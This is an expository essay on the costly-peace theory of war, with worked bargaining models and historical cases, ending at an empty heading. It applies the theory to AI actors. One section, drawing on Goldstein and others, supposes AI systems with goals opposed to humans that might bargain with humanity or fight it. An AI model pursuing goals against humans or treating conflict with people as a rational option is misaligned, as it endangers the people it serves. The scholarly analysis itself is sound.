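# Costly Peace: The Price of Arming as a Cause of War Among AI Actors

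## Why war is a puzzle and what it means for peace to be costly

Costly peace is an explanation of war that political scientists and economists have developed since the 1990s. Many rivals stay at peace only because each keeps an army strong enough to deter the other, and that army costs money every year. A government may conclude that a war that permanently removed its rival would cost less than decades of deterrence. Both governments could reach that conclusion even if they knew each other's full strength and neither was gaining on the other. Most other explanations of war between rational governments depend on hidden information or shifting power.

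Arming here means spending whose only return is a better position against a rival, whether to deter, defend or coerce. An armed peace is one that holds because both sides keep arming. It is one form of costly peace, which is any peace in which the parties destroy or forgo value they could have enjoyed. The theory was developed for states, but it applies to any two parties that want the same thing and are able to fight over it. They might be states that depend on artificial intelligence for their power, or AI systems that hold resources and pursue their own goals.

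### The bargain that should always exist

War is expensive, and both sides know this beforehand, so it is puzzling that they don't settle on the likely result without fighting and save what the war would cost them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most standard explanations do not solve this puzzle. No world government stops states from fighting, and leaders sometimes expect to gain more from a war than they lose. These facts make war look attractive, but they do not explain why the two sides failed to find a deal that both preferred to war.

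In Fearon's model, two states dispute a stake worth 1, such as a province. State 1 would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs State 1 an amount c₁ and State 2 an amount c₂, in the same units as the stake. State 1's expected payoff from war is p − c₁, and State 2's is 1 − p − c₂.

The two states could instead divide the province peacefully, with a share x for State 1 and 1 − x for State 2. State 1 prefers the division to war if x is larger than p − c₁. State 2 prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c₂, that is, if x is smaller than p + c₂. Both states therefore prefer any x between p − c₁ and p + c₂ to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is c₁ + c₂, the value that a war would destroy.

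If State 1 would win a war with probability p = 0.6 and fighting would cost each side 0.1 of the prize, war is worth 0.5 to State 1 and 0.3 to State 2. Those values add up to 0.8 because fighting uses up the other 0.2. Both states prefer any peaceful split that gives State 1 between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. A split of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, leaves each state 0.1 better off than fighting.

The result needs only three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if the states disagree about it; the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the stake is divisible. Fearon granted that an indivisible stake, such as a throne, could in principle cause a war, but doubted that it often does, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a bargain both sides prefer to war exists even when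 the stake cannot be split, though there may be no way to hold the parties to it.

### Two usual explanations of war

States can miss the bargain because of private information, meaning knowledge of one's own strength or resolve that the rival lacks and that one has reason to misstate. Suppose State 2 has good reason, unknown to State 1, to put its own chance of victory at 0.7 rather than 0.4. State 2 will hold out for 0.6 and State 1 for 0.5, which together exceed the stake of 1. Talking does not easily solve this, because a weak state would make the same boasts as a strong one. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, and the Russians would have had little reason to believe Japan anyway.

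The other usual explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. The classic case is a foreseeable shift in power. Suppose State 1's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. From then on it can demand the whole stake, since State 2 would get nothing by fighting. State 1 would promise today to remain content with 0.6, but nothing would bind it once it had grown stronger, so State 2 may prefer to fight now. Fearon stressed that the declining state may do so even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing power, though Fearon judged that it only made them more willing to run risks and did not cause the war by itself. A large first-strike advantage can also make a deal impossible to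 keep, and Powell showed that both cases rest on the same mechanism, a large and rapid change in relative power.

### Why peace was free

When neither obstacle is present, the standard model always predicts peace, however much one side has to concede. State 2 can offer State 1 its war value of 0.5 and keep 0.5 for itself, compared with the 0.3 it could expect from fighting. State 2 keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so it always does better by appeasing. Powell thought this gave a strange reading of 1939. Over that year, the British government became less willing to settle as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, whereas on the standard account better knowledge should have brought a deal closer. As Powell admitted, his interpretation rests on a guess about what Hitler would have done had he been certain that Britain would fight, but it suggests that the models leave something out.

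The founding models leave out the cost of peace. Coe (2012) pointed out in the Harvard dissertation *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that these models make peace cheaper than war "by construction". Fighting is the only act in them that destroys any value. The probability p must come from armies of some size, yet nobody in Fearon's model pays for those armies. This was a sensible simplification because it shows the puzzle in its starkest form, but it also assumes from the start that war is the more wasteful choice.

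Suppose the two states in the province example must spend a total of 0.15 on arms to keep each other from attacking, and that a war would end the need for this spending. Peace then leaves only 0.85 to divide, but the states still need at least 0.8 between them to prefer peace to war. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. If arms spending exceeded 0.2, no division could satisfy both states.

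In the standard model, a war always leaves at least one side worse off than a peace it could have had. Coe argued that when peace is more costly than war, war increases the total left for the parties, so at least one of them gains in expectation and perhaps both do. Sanctions or other measures that raise the cost of war can then do harm by keeping two rivals in a peace that costs them more than the war would have. But these models all treat each state as a single actor, so a war that "improves welfare" in this sense may still be a disaster for the people who fight it. Fearon deliberately set aside the case of leaders who take the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs.

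Both states would be better off if neither armed, since a peace without arms beats both an armed peace and a war. Coe argues that private information and commitment problems prevent this deal too, because neither state can be sure that the other has really disarmed or will stay disarmed. These problems explain why rivals waste anything at all, and the relative costs determine whether they waste it on arms or on a war. Coe still presents costly peace as a third rationalist explanation alongside these two, which seems slightly generous, since it depends on them. But costly peace can lead to war without a power shift and without either side being mistaken about the other, which are the things people normally look for when they ask whether a war is coming. An arms limit that both sides could trust would remove this reason to fight.

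### Where the idea came from

Powell observed that economists who modelled conflict had usually made the parties choose between arms and consumption but given them no explicit decision to attack. Political scientists had typically included that decision but left out the cost of arms. Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) had already combined the two in a model where two states repeatedly divide their resources between arms and other uses and decide whether to attack, but its main results concern the conditions under which neither attacks.

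Near the end of his 2006 article on commitment problems, Powell argues that a state may prefer war simply because deterring its rival forever is too expensive, even if no shift in power is involved. He cites a letter that President Eisenhower sent to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1953. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying ready at every moment to inflict the greater loss, but he worried that the cost, if it continued indefinitely, would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The letter is not a pure case, because the Soviet Union had yet to build a large nuclear force and Eisenhower was also wondering about the best moment to strike. The United States did not attack, but Eisenhower did weigh the cost of deterrence as a reason for starting a war.

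Coe's dissertation, which Powell helped advise, named the explanation and applied it to actual wars. It identified three sources of costly peace. The first was arming, which Coe used to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The second was pressure from outsiders, such as the sanctions that helped to set Iraqis against their government after the Gulf War of 1991. The third was predation, in which one side extracts tribute from the other and so discourages it from producing. Coe saw this behind the American War of Independence. Coe credited Powell and several economists with the underlying idea, but thought earlier work had not shown that it could account for real wars.

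Later models still include the cost of arming. In Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, a state that arms to deter its rival lowers the value of its own peace, which in turn affects how much arming deterrence requires. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, added trade that a war would cut off. War in their model destroys resources but also spares the winner future arming. When war is destructive enough, peace is stable even with negligible gains from trade, and if those gains are large for both countries, peace may require no arms.

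### Two kinds of AI actor

An AI actor can be a state or an organisation that depends on AI for its power. People still make the decisions, and the rivalry may be an old one, but a growing share of the spending goes into AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the interests driving a conflict also give the parties a reason to adopt AI to gain an advantage, and that handing decisions to AI agents could in some circumstances make conflict faster and larger. It adds that AI might also help settle disputes, for instance by monitoring agreements. The most discussed case is a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats this as an arms race with the usual cost, since money spent on military AI can't be spent on things like medical research. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies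 Fearon's two explanations to the same states and puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information.

An AI actor can also be an AI system that controls resources and pursues its own goals. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) gives the fullest description of such a system. Its goals conflict with those of humans, it can anticipate and plan around what others will do, and its power is roughly at a human level. Bargaining theory applies only if the last condition holds, because a much weaker system would pose little threat and a much stronger one would have no need to bargain. The system could be a single agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union or government of different systems acting together. AI systems may also have disputes with one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of dividing compute, the chips and data centres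 that train and run AI systems.

Goldstein adopts Fearon's framework, including its assumption that peace destroys nothing. He lists resources spent on weapons instead of civilian goods among the costs of going to war. But if humans and AI systems each had to guard the peace between them, they would need to spend resources on weapons in peacetime too.

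## When an armed peace costs more than a war

In the province example, the two states bought arms only once. Real rivals pay for a deterrent every year, while most of the cost of a war comes at once. For example, a war might cost 60% of the province's yearly income, while arms cost 10% of it every year. To compare the two, the rivals have to work out how much future arms spending a war would save and how much they care about the future.

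### Deriving the condition

Suppose the province yields an income worth 1 per year to the two states together. They spend a combined A per year on arms, and neither attacks as long as both keep spending. Each peaceful year then leaves 1 − A to divide. The states value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, the income of the year after at δ², and so on. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so to the two states together a lasting armed peace is worth

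(1 − A)/(1 − δ).

A war costs them W between them, and they bear this cost once. With probability D the war is decisive, which means that it ends the rivalry and the survivor no longer has to arm against the loser. Even then the survivor may have to hold down remnants of the enemy or deter other neighbours, so it goes on spending r per year. This residual arming leaves it 1 − r a year. With probability 1 − D the war settles nothing, and both states go back to the old peace with its old arms bill. War is therefore worth

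D(1 − r)/(1 − δ) + (1 − D)(1 − A)/(1 − δ) − W.

Subtracting the value of peace cancels most of this. War leaves more to share than peace when

D(A − r)/(1 − δ) > W.

The left side is all the future arms spending that the states can expect a war to save them, and the right side is the cost of the war.

This simplifies a condition that Coe derived. In the general version, the costs of peace are enough to cause a war if and only if they exceed the costs of war, which include any costs of peace that will remain afterwards, such as residual arming. The chance D makes explicit something Coe mostly took for granted. In Coe's model of the United States and Iraq, for instance, every war ends in complete victory for one side, which corresponds to D = 1.

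With A = 0.10, r = 0.02, W = 0.6, D = 1 and δ = 0.9, peace leaves 0.9 a year, which is worth 0.9/0.1 = 9.0. War leaves the survivor 0.98 a year, which is worth 9.8, or 9.2 after subtracting the war's cost of 0.6. War is therefore worth 0.2 more than peace.

If two states together expect more from war than an armed peace would leave them, no division of the peace can satisfy both. Suppose State 1 would win with probability 0.6 and the two states would split the cost of the war equally. State 1 then expects 0.6 × 9.8 − 0.3 = 5.58 from fighting and State 2 expects 0.4 × 9.8 − 0.3 = 3.62. To match these amounts, a peace would have to provide a yearly income of 0.558 to State 1 and 0.362 to State 2, or 0.92 in total, but an armed peace leaves only 0.90. Different odds would change what each state demands but not the sum, so the condition is the same for lopsided and even rivalries, provided the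 arms bill is the same. It also doesn't matter who makes the offers because, as Coe notes, the result depends only on whether any surplus exists to bargain over.

McBride and Skaperdas had already derived almost the same inequality for rival groups inside a poor country in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005). In their model, one group offers the other a yearly payment to keep the peace. The payment has to be large enough that the recipient would not rather fight and small enough that the payer would not. Such a payment exists only if a war would destroy at least as much output as the two groups will spend on arms in all later periods, discounted. The savings on arms start one period after the war because the groups have already bought this period's arms. That delay would reduce the saving in the example from 0.8 to 0.72, which still exceeds 0.6.

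A peace that passes this test can still fail. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's trade model, both countries would sometimes be better off settling, yet one gains by arming more heavily than its rival expects and attacking, because it might then take the whole resource and save on arms afterwards. An expensive peace also leaves less room for error. If A were 0.07 in the example, peace would be worth 9.3 and war 9.2, so a deal would be possible. But if the two states overrated their chances of winning by a combined total of little more than one percentage point, no deal would satisfy both. With no arms spending before or after the war, they could overrate their chances by a combined six points and still find a deal.

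### What each variable does

The table below changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| D falls from 1 to 0.7 | 9.0 | 8.96 |
| A falls from 0.10 to 0.07 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| r rises from 0.02 to 0.05 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| W rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Any one of these changes restores peace, but the example is close to the threshold between peace and war. If the two states had to spend 0.2 a year to deter each other, peace would be worth only 8.0, and none of the other changes in the table would be enough to prevent war.

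The condition contains A − r rather than A because arms spending is a reason for war only to the extent that war would end it. An army that a state would keep anyway, to deter a third country or control its own territory, gives it no reason to fight this rival. McBride and Skaperdas assume in their basic model that the winner stops arming. This makes war look better than it usually is, because a real winner has to hold what it has won. In the example, residual arming of 0.04 a year is enough to eliminate the advantage of war.

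Decisiveness has a similar effect. At D = 0.7, the expected saving falls from 0.8 to 0.56, which is less than the cost of the war. The break-even point is D = 0.75, so a one-in-four chance that the war would leave both rivals standing removes the reason to fight.

Leaders have often been wrong about this. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) lists wars that the attackers expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. Such mistakes cost more than D alone would suggest, because an indecisive war is usually also a long one, which raises W. The most that any war could save in the example is the whole future arms bill, worth 1.0, but there is no limit on what a war could cost. A war that cost 2 instead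 of 0.6 would leave the states much worse off even if it ended the rivalry for good.

A low D does not guarantee peace either, since states have other reasons to fight. Bressler and colleagues describe how Japan's warlords fought each other for more than a century from about 1467, even though they lacked the means to conquer and hold large territories. Three successive leaders then found ways to make conquest last, and the country was at peace from 1600 to 1868. The final wars fit the costly-peace account well, because they ended a very expensive situation. For most of the period, though, the warlords were paying for both wars and arms.

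### Why patience can favour war

The war in the example costs 0.6 and saves 0.08 a year, so it takes seven and a half years to pay for itself. The term 1/(1 − δ) works like the number of years the rivals take into account. At δ = 0.9 it is ten, so war costs them less than armed peace, but at δ = 0.8 it is five, and the two states prefer to keep paying for arms.

This reverses the usual expectation in game theory that patience helps cooperation. A player who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round, and a patient player minds that more. The "folk theorem" generalizes this argument to show that in a repeated game, players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that is better for them than open conflict. But the argument requires the same players to meet again under the same conditions. A decisive war eliminates one of them, so it cannot punish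 the other later.

Suppose the two states have disarmed and divide the whole income equally, so that each expects 5.0. One of them arms in secret and attacks, with a 0.8 chance of winning a decisive war. Before subtracting the price of the weapons, it expects 0.8 × 9.8 − 0.3 = 7.54, a gain of 2.54. The gain is only 1.12 at δ = 0.8 but 5.38 at δ = 0.95. Patience makes betrayal more tempting because the prize is permanent. If the victim were likely to survive the attack and retaliate, patience would help deter betrayal, as it usually does.

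McBride and Skaperdas add that folk theorems only describe what could happen. Cooperation in these games depends on threats that the players may not want to carry out when the time comes, since both would then gain by making a new deal. McBride and Skaperdas study strategies that depend only on the current situation, not on who cheated whom before. Among such strategies, patience makes war more likely, both directly and because groups that care more about the future arm more. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) found a similar tradeoff in an earlier model, where settling is always better in the short run but a state that settles gives up its chance of a lasting advantage.

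This effect depends on the assumption, in the condition above, that a war does its damage once while arming goes on for ever. Coe and Bressler et al. both treat the cost of war as a yearly charge, for mathematical convenience, and patience then largely drops out because it multiplies both sides. At δ = 0.9, a yearly loss of 0.06 adds up to the same 0.6 as before. At δ = 0.8 it adds up to only 0.3, so war is worth 4.6 against 4.5 for peace, and the less patient states fight too. Patience therefore favours war to the extent that the damage is temporary. Cities and railways can recover in a decade or two, but the dead do not come back, and a ruined state may never regain its former income.

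Rivalries can also end without a war. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that this one dissolves peacefully, perhaps because one government falls and its successor has no quarrel with the neighbour. A war would then save arms spending only in the years when the rivalry would have continued. The expected saving in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.42, well below the cost of the war. In 1953 Eisenhower worried about a cost that would "continue indefinitely". The Soviet Union dissolved 38 years later, and the United States never had to choose between the two outcomes he feared. He could not have known that, but a government overstates the case for war if it treats its arms bill as permanent when there is a reasonable chance that the rivalry will end peacefully.

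### Why the rivals do not simply stop arming

In the example, an unarmed peace would be worth 10, more than either the armed peace or the war. One objection is that two rational states should agree to an unarmed peace and keep the extra value.

Coe's reply rests on three conditions, which come from the model of American containment of Iraq but apply more widely. A state that gained a military advantage could not promise not to use it to demand a better deal. Its rival could not police it perfectly, at no cost, and quickly enough to respond before it gained the advantage. And the state could not promise not to seek the advantage in the first place. Coe argues that the waste occurs only when all three conditions hold. If a state could bind itself never to exploit new weapons, its rival would not care whether it built them. With perfect policing and an instant response, the state would gain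 nothing by building them. If it could bind itself not to build them, there would be nothing to police.

A threat to punish cheating is a limited deterrent, because cheating may succeed or go unnoticed. Suppose a secret weapons programme has a 0.3 chance of succeeding within a year and, if it doesn't, a 0.2 chance of being noticed by the rival. The cheater's chance of being punished is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so cheating is worthwhile unless the punishment would be more than about twice as bad as success would be good. Better inspections would raise the chance of detection, but they take resources, and a state may not want its rival to see everything they would reveal.

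Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, find that two sides can sometimes stay unarmed with no one to enforce the deal and no threat of later punishment. If both expect peace, neither has any use for weapons, which tempts each to arm and attack the other. If war destroys nothing, an unarmed peace always fails for this reason. It can hold if war is destructive enough, each side's output is fairly safe from seizure, and the two start with roughly equal resources. The poorer side is usually more tempted to attack, so a transfer from the richer side can help, but only where an unarmed peace would be possible between more equal rivals. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also cite a count of 26 countries, out of 196, that have no army. Seven of those rely on treaties under which another state protects them, so their peace still depends partly on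 that state's arms.

Scholars disagree about whether costly peace is a separate explanation of war. Slantchev (2010) modelled governments that borrow to arm and must repay the debt if they settle or win but may repudiate it if they lose. The debt makes a peaceful settlement wasteful, and Slantchev concludes that neither commitment problems nor hidden information cause the resulting war. McBride and Skaperdas, by contrast, trace war to rivals' inability to enforce long-term contracts on arms, which is effectively a commitment problem. Coe takes a middle position, tracing the waste to commitment problems or hidden information and only the choice of war to relative costs. The separate name is useful because a commitment problem doesn't lead to war when arming can contain it at a tolerable cost, and an analyst who ignores that option will predict too many wars.

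Wars caused by costly peace are hard to identify because nearly every war follows some shift in power and heavy spending on arms, whatever caused it. Coe suggests attributing a war to costly peace only if the rivals could have managed other problems, such as a shift in power, without fighting. Both sides must also have expected the peace itself to be expensive; it isn't enough for one side to be unhappy with its share. Finally, there must be a reason why war would end the expense when no agreement could. Coe considers this the hardest requirement to meet and describes finding the main cause of any war as "a black art".

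### Can a war leave both sides better off?

If the two states in the example are equally strong and share the cost of war equally, each expects 4.6 from fighting. An equal split under armed peace would give each 4.5. Each therefore expects to gain 0.1 by going to war, which is impossible in the standard model.

Making war more expensive can leave the states worse off. Suppose outside powers threaten sanctions that would raise W from 0.6 to 0.7. The states still fight, and together they end up with 9.1 instead of 9.2. If the sanctions raised W to 0.9, the states would keep the peace, but that peace is worth 9.0, less than the 9.2 they would have had from war without sanctions. In the standard model, a large enough increase in the cost of war always leaves the parties better off. Here it does so only if it also lowers the cost of peace enough, for instance because rivals with less reason to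 attack need smaller armies. An outsider would do more for the two states by helping them cut their arms bill from 0.10 to 0.07, since peace would then be worth 9.3 and they would have no reason to fight.

Coe concludes that outsiders should stop a war only if they have some reason to think that costly peace is not its cause. This advice relies on several assumptions that mostly favour war, and perhaps the most important is risk neutrality. A risk-neutral state is indifferent between 4.6 for certain and a gamble worth 4.6 on average. The war in the example is such a gamble, with an equal chance of gaining 9.5 or losing 0.3, while peace gives 4.5 for certain. If a state valued the last unit it could win about 8% less than the first, with a steady decline in between, peace would already be as good as war. Coe points out that risk aversion does not change the results qualitatively, and this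 is true because a high enough arms bill will still make war attractive. But the bill may have to be much higher. Suppose that quadrupling a state's holdings only doubled the value it placed on them, and that the loser ended up with nothing. Both states would then prefer to fight only if arms took more than half the province's income every year, compared with 8% for risk-neutral states in the same position.

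The assumption that each state is a single actor matters too. Suppose instead that the rulers on both sides bear the full cost of arms, because it competes with other things they want to spend money on, but only a third of the cost of war. They would fight as soon as arms took more than 4% of the income, and their populations would lose from any such war unless arms took more than 8%. The bias can also favor peace, since generals and arms manufacturers may benefit from a costly peace and resist both a war and a treaty that would end it. Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) is one attempt to bring politics into the model. In it, the citizens of a democracy extend full rights to the people of any territory they conquer. Two democracies never fight in this model, but a pair that includes an autocracy sometimes does when fighting is cheaper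 than deterrence.

Both parties can also prefer war to an armed peace when another option would be better than either. Bressler and colleagues accept that a decisive war can be better than continued costly peace, but they stress that two states would do better to federate, because a union removes the need to arm against each other without the destruction of war. In the example, a union that kept only the residual arms would be worth 9.8. Federation may be no easier to reach than disarmament, because each state must trust institutions that the other could capture. Bressler and colleagues defend consolidation through war only where federation is impossible.

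W includes only the two belligerents' losses, not the harm to outsiders from refugees entering neighbouring countries, lost trade and the danger that others join in. Peace can harm outsiders too, for example when weapons aimed at one rival frighten a third state into arming. But in the example, the two belligerents gain only 0.2 from the war, about 2% of what the province is worth to them. If the war's net harm to everyone else exceeded 0.2, the world as a whole would be better off with the armed peace.

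## What sets the size of the arms bill

The province example assumed a combined arms bill of 0.10 a year. In practice, each rival decides how much to spend based on what the other could gain by attacking. A lower cost of war therefore makes war more attractive relative to an armed peace, and it also raises the arms bill, because a rival with little to lose from fighting is harder to deter.

### Just enough to deter

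In Powell's 1993 model, two states with fixed incomes take turns dividing their income between arms and other spending and deciding whether to attack. Each state's arms stay fixed until its next turn. If neither attacks, each keeps its income. A war eliminates one state, and the winner takes the loser's income and no longer has to arm against it. The states do not bargain, so arms are useful only for winning a war or preventing one.

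A state in this position wants to spend just enough to deter its rival, meaning the smallest amount that leaves the rival with nothing to gain from arming and attacking.

Suppose each state in the province owns half of the income, 0.5 a year, and δ is 0.9 as before. Defenders have an advantage, so an attacker needs twice the defender's arms for an even chance. A war costs each side 3, far more than in the earlier example. State 2 spends 0.05 a year on arms. State 1's best attack is to spend a full year's income on arms, which gives it a 5/6 chance of winning. Victory would bring it the whole province's income from the next year onwards, worth 9.0 today, so attacking is worth 5/6 × 9.0 − 3 = 4.5. If State 1 also spends 0.05 a year and stays at peace, it keeps 0.45 a year, which is also worth 4.5, so it has no reason to attack. If State 2 cut its spending to 0.04, an attack would be worth about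 4.76 and State 1 would go to war. The two states together therefore have to spend 0.10 a year, the figure assumed earlier.

If the war cost each side only 2, each state would have to spend 0.2 a year, or 40% of its income. The cheaper war directly causes only part of this increase. If peace were still worth 4.5 to the rival, spending about 0.096 a year would deter it. But once both states spend 0.096, peace is worth only about 4.04 to each, so each is harder to deter and both must spend more. This continues until both spend 0.2 and peace is worth 3.0.

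At a war cost of 1.9, no level of arms keeps the peace. Up to about 0.22 a year, extra arms on both sides reduce the value of an attack faster than the value of peace, but at that level an attack is still worth slightly more, about 2.84 against 2.76. Above that level, peace loses value faster than an attack does. Both states therefore expect a war, put everything into arms and fight, and each expects to end up with 2.6. Both would do better to stay at 0.2 and keep the peace, but a state that did so would be vulnerable to a rival that spent 0.5 and attacked. Deterrence that takes too much of the budget can therefore lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off.

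Powell proved that when the conditions for peace hold, one peaceful outcome is better for both states than any other. In the example, the condition is that some affordable level of arms makes attacking pointless. Powell also concluded that anarchy, the absence of a government above the states, has little significance specific to international politics. That seems right for this model, since the two parties need not be states. The model requires only that they pay for their own protection and that one can eliminate the other.

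### How far rivals can cut arms together

A state with a stronger army may also get a better deal in peacetime on fishing grounds, trade terms or the treatment of an ally. Fearon's 2018 model includes disputes of this kind. In each period, both states choose their arms, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they settle the disputed issues, and the better-armed state gets more of what it wants.

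This gives the states a second reason to arm, but they can limit the spending it causes. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 0.4 a year and the states share them in proportion to their arms. If they compete freely, each will spend 0.1 a year and get half of the issues. They would get the same shares if each spent only 0.05. A state that broke an agreement to spend 0.05 would gain about 0.017 in the first year, but if its rival then went back to competing, it would lose 0.05 in every later year. States that care enough about the future can keep the agreement without outside enforcement.

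The "war constraint" limits how far they can go. If both states have an income of y, spend a on arms and share issues worth s equally, they can keep the peace only if

(y − a + s/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ y − b + p(b, a) × V

for every amount b that one of them could spend on a surprise attack. The left side is the value of staying at peace for ever. On the right, p(b, a) is the attacker's chance of winning and V is the value of victory after paying for the war. The two states do best at the lowest a that satisfies this condition. If they cut further, one of them will attack, since a state that wins a decisive war has no one left to punish it.

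Anything that increases the right side, such as more valuable territory to conquer, smaller losses from war or better odds for the attacker, forces both states to keep more arms. Fearon contrasts this with the usual account of the security dilemma, in which peaceful states arm because they are unsure whether their neighbours are also peaceful. Reassurance could help those states, but not the states in Fearon's model, which already know what each other wants. The waste in his model comes from the same feedback between arms and the value of peace as in the province.

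Germany in the 1930s shows how arming can undermine peace, although Hitler was arming for conquest, not deterrence. Bressler and colleagues cite the historian Adam Tooze's account, in which military spending rose from 1% of national income in 1933 to 20% in 1938. Many German cities were rationing butter and meat by 1935. Friedrich Fromm, who ran the army's central administration, warned that completing the programme without going to war would do great economic damage, because a large part of industry would have to return to civilian work. Tooze's evidence suggests that peace would have been hard to sustain even if Hitler had changed his mind.

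Bressler and colleagues find a similar problem in Japan after Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified it in 1590. Hideyoshi had perhaps a quarter of a million experienced soldiers and no enemies left at home, and he had won over many lords by promising them the spoils of later conquests. He could keep paying for the army, disband it or use it, and in 1592 he invaded Korea. The war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. In the condition for war, this counts as high residual arming, because the army had become hard to disband.

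### Hawks, doves and deterrers

Both models can produce a steady armed peace. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, showed that this depends on seemingly minor details. In their model, two countries choose their arms at the same time in every period, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to fight. The model has no disputed issues for arms to influence.

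If both countries spend the same amount on arms and war is costly enough that neither wants to attack, either can spend slightly less, because its rival would not find the small advantage worth a war. But if arms fall far enough, one of them gains by arming heavily and attacking. No fixed level of arms is stable unless war and peace happen to be worth exactly the same. In Powell's model, states avoid this problem because they take turns, so a state that cuts its arms cannot reverse the cut before its rival responds. In Fearon's model, a state that cuts its arms also gets less of what it wants on the disputed issues.

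Jackson and Morelli find three possible outcomes, depending on the cost of war. Suppose each country has an income of 100 a year and values next year's income at half of this year's. The winner of a war gains half of the loser's income, the loser is left with nothing, and the chance of winning is proportional to arms. If a war costs each country more than 50, neither arms and there is peace. If it costs less than 12.5, each spends 37.5 on arms and they fight at once. This second case is a war caused by costly peace. The two countries are evenly matched, and each expects 137.5 minus the cost of war from fighting, compared with 125 from keeping the peace at that level of arms for ever. The case covers a wider range of war costs when countries are more patient. If they valued next year's income at 0.6 of this year's, war would be certain at any cost below about 47.

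Between these limits, war may or may not break out in any given year, and countries end up with different levels of arms. Jackson and Morelli sort them into doves, hawks and deterrers. Doves arm lightly and never attack. Hawks arm heavily and attack doves. Deterrers have enough arms to discourage hawks from attacking them but not enough to make attacking a dove worthwhile. In the model, each country picks its level at random, but the result can also describe many countries that each have a fixed policy and can't be sure whom they will face.

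The model does not work without deterrers. If there were only hawks and doves, a dove that became a hawk would gain against other doves. It would gain even more against hawks, because its odds would improve by the same amount and it would also avoid a war. Being a hawk would therefore always be better, leaving no doves to attack. Deterrers prevent this because a hawk that meets one has paid for a large army it cannot use.

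For example, suppose doves spend 10 a year, deterrers 20 and hawks 30. A war costs each side 20, a hawk beats a dove nine times in ten, and no other pair has a reason to fight. A hawk gains 35 more from attacking a dove than from peace but spends 10 more than a deterrer, so the two policies are equally good only if 29% of countries (10/35) are doves. A dove spends 10 less than a deterrer but loses 85 when a hawk attacks it, so those two policies are equally good only if 12% of countries (10/85) are hawks. The rest are deterrers. Two countries picked at random will be a hawk and a dove, and so go to war, about 7% of the time.

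Better weapons make war less likely. If hawks beat doves 95% of the time instead of 90%, attacking is more tempting and being a dove is more dangerous. The three policies then remain equally good only if hawks meet fewer doves and doves meet fewer hawks. The share of doves falls to 24% and the share of hawks to 11%, more countries become deterrers, and the chance of war falls to about 5%. Cheaper arms for hawks have a similar effect. If hawks spent 28 instead of 30, the chance of war would also fall to about 5%.

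In the example, though, nobody gains from the extra peace. Every country's expected payoff is still the same as a deterrer's, and deterrers still spend 20 a year. More countries now buy arms to prevent war, and that spending offsets the benefit of having fewer wars. Jackson and Morelli also find that a higher cost of war has no clear effect on the chance of war in this middle range, because it discourages hawks but also makes being a dove safer.

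Better diplomacy has mixed effects too. Jackson and Morelli add a chance that a dove can pay a hawk not to attack, under a deal that binds both for one period. If such deals were possible half the time in the example, hawks would rise from 12% to 17% of countries, because doves could tolerate more of them. The chance of war would fall from about 7% to about 5%, but in years when no deal was available it would be nearly 10%. Jackson and Morelli report that data on states from 1816 to 2000 match their predictions that, as settlement becomes easier, wars become less frequent while disputes and differences in armament grow. The match is weak evidence, because much else changed over that period, such as the number of states, and nuclear weapons were invented.

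A settlement of this kind does not end the arms bill. In a model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023), two states that settle avoid destruction and go on trading, but they must renegotiate every period, and each arms again to improve its position.

Powell's model and Jackson and Morelli's both ignore that weapons last. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) lets arms accumulate from one period to the next. Two equal states may then keep building until neither could gain enough of an advantage from a sudden one-period build-up to attack. Suppose each can add 2 units of arms a year, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. If both have 2 units, a state that adds 2 more while its rival does nothing has a 67% chance of winning. If both have 10, the same build-up gives it only a 55% chance. After reaching a stable level, the states would have to pay only for upkeep and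 replacement. This weakens the costly-peace motive in an old rivalry, because a war can't recover money already spent on weapons. But if new technology keeps making old weapons obsolete, the states have to keep paying to build up.

### When nobody needs to arm

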